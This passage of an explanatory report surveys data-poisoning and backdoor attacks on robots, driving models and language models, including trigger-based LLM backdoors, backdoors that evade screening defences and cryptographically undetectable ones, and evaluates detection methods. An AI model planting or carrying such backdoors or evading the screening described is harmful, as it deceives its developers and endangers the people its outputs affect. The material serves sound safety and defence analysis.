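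In functional safety terms, a frozen arm is a loss of availability, and it endangers nobody when the arm is only handling a Lego brick. But the poisoned model sends the arm to its fixed position whatever the cameras show, which could endanger a person nearby if the arm were carrying a heavy load. Bühler and Schutera did not test more harmful aims, such as making the arm carry out a different task.

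The results are limited to one task, one model, one robot and one trigger word, in a laboratory. The trigger word alone lowered the clean model's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%. It therefore accounts for about 22 of the 50 percentage points lost after three poisoned episodes, and the poison for about 28. The evidence that normal behaviour survived the poisoning comes from only 30 trials per version. With so few, the true success rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower, so a moderate side effect of the poison could have gone unnoticed. The experimenters also trained only one model for each number of poisoned episodes, so some of the difference between one and three may be due to chance in training.

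None of this accounts for the large difference in the three-episode result. The clean model succeeded in 25 of 90 trials, while the poisoned model never succeeded. The attack required less than a minute of altered recordings.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best evidence on how the amount of poison needed depends on the size of the data set comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training). The larger models received more text, normally about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

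They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 in all the models. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The effect was much the same in both, although the share was more than 20 times smaller in the largest.

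Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

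The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the new behaviour when many of them were in the same training step, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate steps. Later training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

Souly and colleagues state that they didn't demonstrate an end-to-end attack. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Producing gibberish is also easy for a model to learn, and a backdoor that requires the model to recognise a situation and act on it may take more examples.

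### Why a count changes the risk estimate

Suppose an attacker can write to a share q of the records in a collection. An attack that needs a share p of the data can succeed only if q is at least p, whatever the size of the collection. An attack that needs a fixed number of records k can succeed once the collection has grown to k/q records, because the attacker can then write to k of them.

Suppose an attacker controls 0.01% of the contributions to a shared collection of driving images. If poisoning requires 1% of the data, the attacker fails however large the collection is, and a developer can regard such a small contributor as harmless. If poisoning requires 250 records, the attacker has enough once the collection reaches 2.5 million, and becomes more dangerous as the collection grows, even though the attacker's share stays the same.

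Poisoned records also become harder to find as the dataset grows. If a collection of 100,000 records contains 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 1,000 will include two or three of them on average. If the collection has 10 million records, the average falls to 0.025.

The number of poisoned episodes an attacker needs depends on which rule holds for robots. LeRobot, the platform that Bühler and Schutera used, had a community collection of 22,900 episodes. They calculate that an attacker who needed 1% of it would have to contribute about 230 poisoned episodes. If the count rule held, three might be enough. They leave open which rule holds, because they tested only one size of data set.

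Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) are more confident. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, they conclude from 41 security studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care system regardless of how much data it was trained on, typically with success rates of 60% or more. They give the example of 250 poisoned images in a million, or 0.025%. Only experiments that vary the size of the data set can support the claim that size doesn't matter, and Souly's team ran such experiments for text. For medical images and vehicle cameras, the claim is a reasonable guess and a prudent one for planning.

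The count rule doesn't cover every attack either. To change the component's answer for crouching workers using only false labels, an attacker had to mislabel 1,001 of the 2,000 images of them, and would have to mislabel 10,001 if there were 20,000. The number rises because the false labels have to outnumber the correct ones for the same kind of image, which isn't necessary when the attacker uses a trigger that never occurs in clean data.

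### Two driving studies

The vehicle experiments published in 2026 used larger doses of poisoned data. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a world model that predicts the next frames of a car's front-camera video. A planner uses the model's internal representation of that future to choose a path. The training set had 28,130 clips, each with four frames for the model to observe and four to predict. In the poisoned clips, a delivery rider with a yellow helmet approached the car in the first four frames and was missing from the next four, which were the original recording. The world model learned to predict that this rider would vanish. The attack left the planner's training data unchanged.

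| Poisoned share | Rider missing from the prediction | Planner drives on when it should slow or stop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

On ordinary clips, the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one in both predicted video quality and planned path accuracy, so a developer would not have noticed the poisoning from those scores.

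In this experiment, the rider whose outfit triggers the backdoor is also the victim. Once the poisoned model is in service, the attacker doesn't have to place a sticker or be near the road, because any rider in that outfit can activate the backdoor. A yard truck whose model was poisoned in the same way might overlook one contractor's staff because of their jackets.

Other road users also appear to partly trigger the backdoor. The full chain of failure occurred in 24.6% of cases with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. These rates are about 2 and 2.5 times the clean model's 12.5%, but that figure is for the yellow-helmeted rider, so the comparison is loose. Any such spillover would endanger more people, but it would also make the developers more likely to find the fault by accident.

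The researchers judged planned paths on recorded video and didn't drive a car, so an unsafe plan never became a collision. A real vehicle might also have had a radar or an emergency brake to catch the mistake. They tested one open-source system with one trigger and didn't look for the smallest share of poisoned data that works. A share of 2.5% meant about 850 poisoned clips in each pass through the data, far more than three robot episodes.

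Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, attacked a model that answers questions about traffic scenes in text. Their backdoor needed two triggers at once: graffiti on a wall in view of the cameras and an instruction in Chinese instead of English. With 2.5% to 10% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked in 87% of cases on average for the smaller version of the model and 90% for the larger. False activations were at or near zero. As in the other driving study, most scores on ordinary tasks went up. The output was text, so the experiment doesn't show what a vehicle would have done with it.

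### Misinformation in a medical model

Poisoned training data can make a medical language model give harmful answers without a trigger. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in a popular training set for language models (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*). According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false information made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

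That rise is small compared with the near-total success of the backdoors. But a backdoor harms people only when its trigger appears, whereas false information about a treatment can reach any patient or doctor who asks about that treatment. The experiment measured the models' answers but not their effect on patients, and a clinician may reject a bad answer. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone, the New York hospital group, that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data". An attacker could therefore try to poison such a model by publishing false information.

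### Ways in

How an attacker gets at the data decides which of these attacks are possible.

Public data sets are the route most open to attackers. Anyone can contribute episodes to a community robotics collection, and Bühler and Schutera note that nobody guarantees the contributors are honest. Bühler and Schutera's own attack reused existing frames, so it needed no robot or new recordings. A company that downloads such a collection trusts every contributor, most of whom it could not identify.

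An attacker could similarly target models trained on online text by changing web pages. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is well over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. Web pages matter less for a camera component, unless its developers collect images from the web.

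Labelling contractors see the data one record at a time and usually change only the labels. Suppose 20 annotators share the yard's 100,000 images equally, 5,000 each. To falsify 250 labels, one annotator would have to mislabel 5% of their images, which is close to the honest error rates in some public data sets. An annotator can't add a trigger to the images but could use something already in them as one, such as a particular jacket. Souly's team mention hostile contractors as a possible route for poisoning fine-tuning data and add that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of web poisoning.

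A pre-trained model carries the effects of other people's training data but does not include the data itself. If the yard's developers start from a public vision model, it may already contain a backdoor before they train it on their own clean images, and Cinà and colleagues describe triggers designed to survive fine-tuning on clean data. An attacker can also tamper with a model without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable AI agent a hidden harmful behaviour, although other advanced agents could detect the edits. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that both poisoned data sets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Developers who outsource all of the training to another firm face a similar problem, because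 they can test the finished model but never see the data the firm used.

Insiders can change training data without breaking in or touching the model's code. Abtahi and colleagues treat routine access as the main threat in hospitals and name radiology technicians, pathology staff, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who have it. The problem grows with federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model together without showing each other their data. This protects patients' privacy, but it also prevents the other hospitals from inspecting the records of a compromised one.

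Retraining on data from service lets outsiders add to the training set through how they behave around the system. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, a company floods users with spam containing a competitor's name until the filter treats the name as a sign of spam. Abtahi's team imagine actors who visit clinics with scripted medical histories, which note-taking software copies into the records that later models learn from. They put the cost at 50,000 to 200,000 dollars, rate their own confidence as low and know of no precedent. In the yard, anyone who can walk past a truck's camera can get into its experience data. That person doesn't choose the labels, but neither do the developers if they let the old component label the images for the new one.

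### What has happened outside laboratories

The documented cases involve chatbots and search engines. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations with its users, picked up offensive statements from them in 2016, and Cinà and colleagues report that the same happened to a Chinese and a Korean chatbot. They also cite an attack on search engines' auto-complete, and a group of extremists who labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. In all these cases people used public channels, the effects were visible to everyone, and the systems were not safety-related. The cases show that people will poison a system when it is easy and they have a motive, but we can learn little from them about hidden backdoors in vehicles or medical devices.

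In a survey cited by Cinà's team, firms that work with machine learning named poisoning as the attack they feared most. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that the firms have experienced such an attack.

Poisoning attacks on safety-related systems remain mostly experimental. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers and lists backdoor threats to the perception, planning and actions of robots and vehicles, but the entries are research attacks with their possible consequences. Abtahi's team label their eight hospital scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. Poisoning is also arguably an indirect way to hurt someone, because the attacker has to reach the data, ensure that the poison survives data cleaning and later training, and then wait for the trigger. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta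 and Passerone, 2026) lists data poisoning as one of eight ways to attack a vehicle's vision system, and some of the others, such as altering a road sign, require no access to the training data.

If a backdoor caused a truck to hit a worker, the accident would look like an ordinary failure to detect the worker. Investigators would find the poisoning only if they searched the training data or tested for a trigger, and they might do neither if an ordinary fault seemed to explain the accident. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weaker evidence that such attacks have not happened than it would be for, say, brake failures, which leave broken parts. It is not a sign of hidden attacks either, since we would expect to see no recorded cases whether there had been no attacks or a few.

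Attackers have already reached the AI software supply chain. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that in November 2026 two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building AI agents appeared on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. They stole credentials for cloud accounts and for services that build and store code. Kovacs describes credential theft, not data poisoning. But the same accounts often also give access to training data, so someone with the credentials could change the data without breaking in again.

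Safety engineers consider foreseeable causes of harm even if they haven't yet led to an accident, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508 extends this analysis to malevolent action. On the present evidence, the analysis should cover poisoning for any learned component whose developers take in data or models from outside. The experiments don't show how often anyone attempts poisoning, and nobody has measured it. A success rate of 90% is the chance that a backdoor works once somebody has planted it and the trigger appears.

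## Why do quality checks and acceptance tests miss poisoned data?

Developers usually judge a learned component by its overall accuracy, which is an average like the training loss and can hide the same failures. Suppose a class makes up a fraction β of the test set, and an attack lowers the component's accuracy on that class from a to b without changing anything else. Overall accuracy then falls by

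β × (a − b),

which cannot be more than β.

Suppose the yard's developers have 10,000 test images in the same mix as the training images, so 200 of them (2%) show a crouching worker. A component that misses every crouching worker loses at most 2 percentage points of accuracy. If the clean version would have found 90% of them, the loss is 1.8 points.

Anyone who could compare the clean and poisoned versions would notice a drop in accuracy from 97% to 95.2%, because chance moves a score of 97% on 10,000 images by only about 0.2 points. But developers who have only ever had the poisoned data have no clean version to compare. They check the component against a target, perhaps 95%, and it still passes. Even a comparison of overall accuracy would not reveal failures on a rarer group. Crouching workers on wet ground in low sun make up 0.04% of the images, so missing all of them would lower accuracy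 by at most 0.04 points, which is well within chance.

### Forty-eight changed labels

Dahme (2025) reports an attack of this kind in *Poisoned Acoustics*, on a network that recognises vehicles by their sound. The data are about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are cars and 2.7% trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the collection, as cars. Over three training runs, the network then classed an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as with clean labels.

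The training set had only about 182 truck recordings, though, so the attack changed more than a quarter of them. Changing the same share of the yard's labels for crouching workers would mean changing over 500 labels.

The unchanged accuracy is odd, though compatible with the bound, which only sets a maximum. If the clean network recognised nearly all trucks, losing 96% of them would lower accuracy by about 2.6 points, to 85%. A network that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points below the clean network, and recognising nearly all trucks would account for most of that difference. Perhaps the clean network recognised few trucks. According to Dahme, it classed almost none of them as cars, but it could have mistaken them for buses. Or the false labels may have stopped the network from mistaking some cars for trucks, which would offset the loss.

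The attack destroyed truck detection, but Dahme gives no per-class results for the clean network, so we can't tell how well it detected trucks. One of the stronger attacks also can't have happened as described, because it flips 192 truck labels and the training set contains fewer than that.

Per-class results would reveal the 48-label attack, since the model classifies nearly every test truck as a car. Checking the label file against a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file before the attack, would also reveal it. But per-class results help only if the developers have separated out the damaged group. In the yard data, crouching workers belong to the class "person", along with 30,000 standing workers. The crouching workers make up about 6% of that class, so missing all of them lowers its accuracy by about 6 points at most.

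A well-made backdoor also passes per-class checks, because every class works normally when the trigger is absent. Dahme's backdoor did not work this way. It added a small white square to the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the relabelled trucks, but the network misclassified 94.9% of test trucks with or without the square. Dahme attributes this to too few correctly labelled trucks remaining for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. The backdoor in *BadDreamer* is a better example of a well-made backdoor, because it did not lower the scores on ordinary clips.

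### What a run of passed tests can show

If a component fails a random test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free tests for that probability to drop to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The yard has 200 test images of crouching workers, and getting all of them right supports only a failure rate below about 1.5%. If those images are frames from just ten incidents, they count as little more than ten tests, and ten passes support only a rate below 26%. For a function that works continuously, testers count hours instead of tests. The least demanding target, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years with one truck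 running day and night, and the most demanding target takes about 340,000 years.

Testers can accept some failures if they run more tests. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) uses the example of a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, the component meets its target if it misses fewer than 149. The calculation holds only if nobody uses the component elsewhere and the conditions stay the same.

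*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that a pass rate would be a suitable estimate if every input were equally likely to cause a failure and the tests covered a large part of the possible inputs, but that neither condition holds for learned components. Randomly sampling test inputs from real operation avoids the first problem, because dangerous conditions then appear in the tests as often as they do in operation.

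Acceptance tests don't help against a trigger that an attacker introduces later. If no test contains the trigger, a backdoored component is as likely to pass as a clean one, so the results don't show whether the component is backdoored, however many tests are run.

Random tests have some chance of catching a trigger that is an everyday object. If the trigger is a contractor's jacket that appears in one frame in 10,000, then 3,000 random frames have about a 26% chance of including it. But testers can't try every possible trigger. A sticker with an 8 by 8 grid of black and white squares can carry 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion, even at a fixed size and position. Networks often respond to inputs that merely resemble the trigger, as the driving model did to a rider in blue. This makes the search easier, but testers can't know in advance by how much.

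### Removing outliers

Developers can also look for poison in the training data, most obviously by removing examples that look unusual. *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) describes one procedure, in which developers use a small set of checked data to build a detector for each class. The detector scores how far an example lies from others with the same label. The developers then score the whole data set, remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain. In a variant aimed at falsified labels, they relabel the suspicious examples instead of removing them.

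Outlier detection works if poisoned examples differ more from clean examples with the same label than those clean examples differ from one another. This was true of some early attacks. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) studied attacks designed to do the most damage to linear classifiers, which base their answer on a weighted sum of the input values. Those attacks were not designed to evade screening, and outlier detectors could find the poisoned examples.

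Outlier removal has also worked on modern networks. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested it on a large set of image-caption pairs from the web. Removing the most outlying 10% of the pairs and retraining from scratch brought the success rate of most backdoor attacks below 1%, with little effect on ordinary performance.

Removing outliers works much less well when the attacker makes the poison resemble clean data. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes an attack that keeps every label correct and alters the images slightly, so that training on them also pushes the network towards the wrong answer for a chosen target. The attacker altered 2,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 4%. Removing the 500 most outlying images from the affected data caught 248 poisoned ones on average, whereas removing 500 at random would have caught 200. Removing the 1,000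 most outlying caught 467, against 400 at random.

Developers can instead compare each example's label with those of the most similar examples. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) points out that this fails when so much of the data is poisoned that the examples most similar to a poisoned one are poisoned too. In the yard, 21 false labels would be a majority among the 40 images of crouching workers on wet ground in low sun, so the comparison would make the correct labels look wrong.

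Even without an attacker, removing outliers can make a component less safe, because rare dangerous cases are outliers too. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) proposes a method that detects poisoned examples by tracking how the network's response to each example changes during training. The paper acknowledges that the method may flag minority classes more often and worsen existing weaknesses on them.

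Suppose the yard's developers remove the 10,000 most unusual of their 100,000 images. If the filter flags images of crouching workers at three times the overall rate, the developers lose 600 of their 2,000 such images. They could easily lose all 40 images with wet ground and low sun. Because of the β bound, overall accuracy can stay steady despite this damage, just as it can despite an attack, so the developers might conclude that the filter did no harm. The small effect on ordinary performance in the experiment with captioned images doesn't rule out such losses either.

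Looking at the flagged images before deleting them would save some of the rare cases, but checking 10,000 images takes a lot of time. Developers can also screen the data by source instead of one example at a time. For language models, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* that text-quality filters remove many harmful samples but keep others.

### Clustering by activations

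A poisoned image can look ordinary and still produce unusual activity inside the network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use this to find backdoors without any trusted data. Their reasoning is that a network recognises a real speed-limit sign by its own features, but recognises a poisoned "speed limit" by the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. The method has five steps:

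1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers from which the network computes its answer.
3. Sort the examples by class and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into the two clusters that fit these numbers best.
5. Train a new network without one of the clusters and use it to classify the examples left out. If it gives most of them their original label, the cluster is probably clean. If it mostly gives them some other label, the cluster is probably poisoned.

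The fifth step is necessary because the fourth produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison. Cluster size is a less reliable sign of poison because clean classes often split about evenly, but some split 70 to 30.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs when 15% or 33% of the speed-limit class were really stop signs with a sticker. Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural variety would confuse the method, and it hardly did.

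Crouching workers in the yard could still cause a false alarm. If they form their own cluster within the class "person", the new network would train without any of them and might then label most of them "no person". By the rule in step five, the developers would conclude that their most important images were poisoned. Chen's team recommend looking at a montage of each suspicious cluster before acting on the result, and a reviewer would probably spot the mistake there.

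The method also depends on the poisoned examples having the wrong label. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested it and other methods on four newer backdoor attacks in which every label is correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class, here 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives the share of test images from other classes that the network assigned to the target class when they contained the trigger.

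| Attack | No screening | Activation clustering | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 7% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 7% | 34% |

Activation clustering stopped one attack and had almost no effect on the other three. FLARE, which uses activations from all the hidden layers, did best on those three. But it left so little useful data that accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%, which is too low for a yard to use the component, however well it resists the trigger.

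### Comparing with verified examples

SAGE itself takes a different approach. It needs a few examples that an expert has examined and confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the main tests there were 22, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on other pictures, measures how similar each remaining training image is to each of the 22. The image then gets the score

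Σ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ),

where sⱼ is its similarity to verified example j, gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. Images that score 0.5 or more go.

Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to each of the two poisoned examples is 0.9, it scores about 0.85 and is removed. If that similarity is only 0.6, it scores about 0.21 and is kept.

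Han and colleagues tried this on three attacks that need no trigger, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and limited the attacks' success to 5% or less. It removed between 769 and 995 images, of which roughly 35% to 51% were clean. Another method, EPIC, discarded about 20,000 images to reach similar protection against the attack from *Witches' Brew*, and fewer than 100 of those were poisoned. SAGE did less well on a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images. This still cut the attack's success from 30% to 10%.

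SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han's team picked the clean examples at random, compared with about 200 when the team took the same number from every class. Yard developers who used the method would therefore want to include crouching workers among their verified images, or SAGE might discard many of the other images of them.

Someone also has to find the two poisoned examples that SAGE needs. Han and colleagues report that 48 professional annotators in *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. SAGE is therefore more useful for cleaning a data set after an incident has exposed some of the poison than for approving a new one. An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike, so that knowing two of them would help little in finding the others. Han and colleagues have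 not tested this.

The same research on annotators also casts doubt on methods that start from a larger set of supposedly clean data, often 100 to 1,000 examples. Five such methods failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

### Signals in generated data

Developers increasingly train models on data that other models have generated, and inspecting this data may not reveal a problem. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" language model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates lists of three-digit numbers. The developers keep only the numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on them. The student then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although no training example mentions cats.

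*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original model fixed and training a small addition to it. A setting called the rank determines the addition's size. In one series of experiments, the teacher model favored wolves, and the student model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32 but only 22% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared when the team trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. When the team removed the instructions used during training, the 50.4% dropped to 12.9%.

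In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified the technique, and their attack survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. The attack worked regardless of which model produced the data or was trained on them, and it could plant behaviour that appears only after a password.

So the fragility of the original effect gives little protection against someone trying to exploit it. But the experiments were on language models, and they don't show whether anything similar happens when a camera component learns from synthetic images or from labels that an older component produced.

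### Guarantees and their conditions

Most screening methods are supported only by experiments, and attackers can design new attacks to evade defenses that worked before. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that a method must work. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense* describes an early result for developers who remove outliers and then train a simple type of classifier. The result gives an approximate upper limit on the damage any poisoning attack could do.

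In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that poison that changes what a model learns must leave a statistical difference between the poisoned and clean data, which a test can look for. Their proof holds however much computing power the attacker has, and the test runs in practical time. In experiments on traffic signs, the test missed poison 1.2 percentage points more often than the best rival but raised false alarms 0.4 points less often. On CIFAR images, it was slightly better on both measures.

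The guarantee is only for detection with a probability better than guessing, which is far from the failure rates that safety standards require. It also applies only to a source of data that was clean at some earlier time, so it doesn't cover a collection that contained poison from the start. And the clean data must be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. Images from a yard change with the seasons, so a test that compares July with January could find a difference that no attacker made.

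### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

There are proofs that a backdoor can escape detection when the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier and then examines the result. It shows two ways for the firm to hide a backdoor.

One backdoor uses digital signatures, which a secret key produces and a public key checks. The firm adds a signature check to the network that overrides the normal answer when the input contains a valid signature, for example in the least significant digits of the pixel values. Anyone with the secret key can slightly alter any image to make the network give whatever answer they want. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ, so no practical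 amount of acceptance testing will reveal the backdoor. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. A customer who inspected the network's internals might still notice the signature check.

The other construction also withstands inspection. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer learns from data. The firm trains the network honestly on the customer's own data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden direction in it. Changing any input slightly in that direction flips the network's answer. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the customer would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe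 is infeasible. The backdoor's weakness is that anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can subtract the two and use the difference on other inputs.

This second proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and no further training of the random part, which is far from a modern vision system. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a large class of deep networks. The backdoored and honest networks are so close statistically that even a test with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish them. This backdoor has a different effect, which is to let whoever holds the secret find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, perhaps a yard with a worker in it and an empty one.

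These constructions do not show that poisoned data are undetectable, because in all of them the attacker controls the training or the finished network, whereas a poisoner controls only some of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor planted through poisoning would probably be detectable.

For backdoors that enter training only through false labels, Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on the attacker's labelled examples teaches a network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a detector for it. An attacker therefore cannot plant a trigger rule that is too complicated for such a defender to learn.

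Kaneko tested this on four language models, with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the poisoned models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance. But the defender in this proof already has examples with the trigger and knows which ones they are. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such examples, and the proof gives no method for finding the first one.

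The impossibility proofs therefore matter most to the yard if the company buys a finished component or has another firm train it. Further training after delivery does not reliably fix the problem, because Goldwasser's team prove that a firm can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers as before and ordinary further training leaves it unchanged. The company could demand a mathematical proof that the firm ran the agreed training procedure, but it would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify where they came from. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself.

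Goldwasser's team also analyse a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The system adds random noise to each live input several times and averages the answers, which cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. The customer has to guess how large the attacker's change will be, and more noise makes the component less accurate on ordinary inputs. A firm that knows the noise level can design its backdoor around a larger change.

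## What happens when the data arriving in operation are wrong or forged?

A component trained on clean data can still make a dangerous mistake if it receives bad data in service. The IET notes that an AI algorithm inherits the imperfections of its input. An attacker may need only a sticker or a radio transmitter to tamper with the live input.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose the yard truck also has a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A worker steps out 12 metres ahead, and both sensors record the scene. The data then pass through several stages before the truck brakes, and each can go wrong.

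| Step | What can go wrong by accident | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar record the scene | Dirt, glare, a failing laser | Alter an object, shine false light into a sensor |
| Each sensor unit adds the time | A clock runs fast or slow | Forge the time |
| The network carries the data | Messages arrive late or not at all | Block, change or replay messages |
| A computer pairs camera frames with lidar scans and combines them (sensor fusion) | The camera has shifted in its mount | Feed in a false position, which distorts the correction for the truck's own movement |
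| The learned component marks the worker | The scene is unlike the training data | Craft an input that produces the wrong output |
| Other software tracks the worker, predicts a path and decides whether to brake | The result comes too late | Place a false object where the truck has to brake for it |

Many errors disappear as the data pass through the system. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025), a review of 121 papers on vehicles, robots and drones, traces how sensor errors spread through such systems. Tracking software usually tolerates an object that vanishes for a single frame, so an attacker who wants to hide a worker has to do so over many frames. An attack's success also depends on details of the software. Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu, doesn't predict paths for objects that are barely moving, so a published attack that relies on a wrong prediction for a parked car would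 probably fail against it.

Later processing steps can also make an error worse. Objects within about five metres of a modern lidar are hard to fake because they return so many points. But an attacker can fake a vehicle at medium range that seems to be moving towards the truck's path. The prediction software projects that movement forward to a collision, and the truck brakes hard.

### Faults, unfamiliar scenes and attacks

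Suppose the lidar returns nothing from a patch of the yard where something is standing. One of its lasers may have failed. A polished tank may be reflecting the pulses away from the sensor, so that the lidar is working properly but the scene is unlike the training data. Or somebody may have put up a mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports simulations in which mirror-like surfaces hid real obstacles from a vehicle's lidar or created false ones, without any transmitter or tampering. The learned component receives much the same gap in the data in all three cases, so it has little basis for telling them apart.

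The truck should slow down or stop in every case, but the operators' next steps depend on the cause. If the lidar is faulty, they should take it out of service and keep its recordings out of the training data. If the scene was unfamiliar, the recordings would fill a gap in the training data. After an attack, the operators should save the recordings as evidence and check any other sensors the attacker could have reached. Replacing the lidar won't prevent another attack, because the attacker can use the mirror again.

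Comparing trucks would help the operators find the cause. If one truck has the gap wherever it goes, its lidar is probably faulty. If every truck has the gap in the same place, the cause is in the yard, and somebody has to inspect that place.

### Altered road signs

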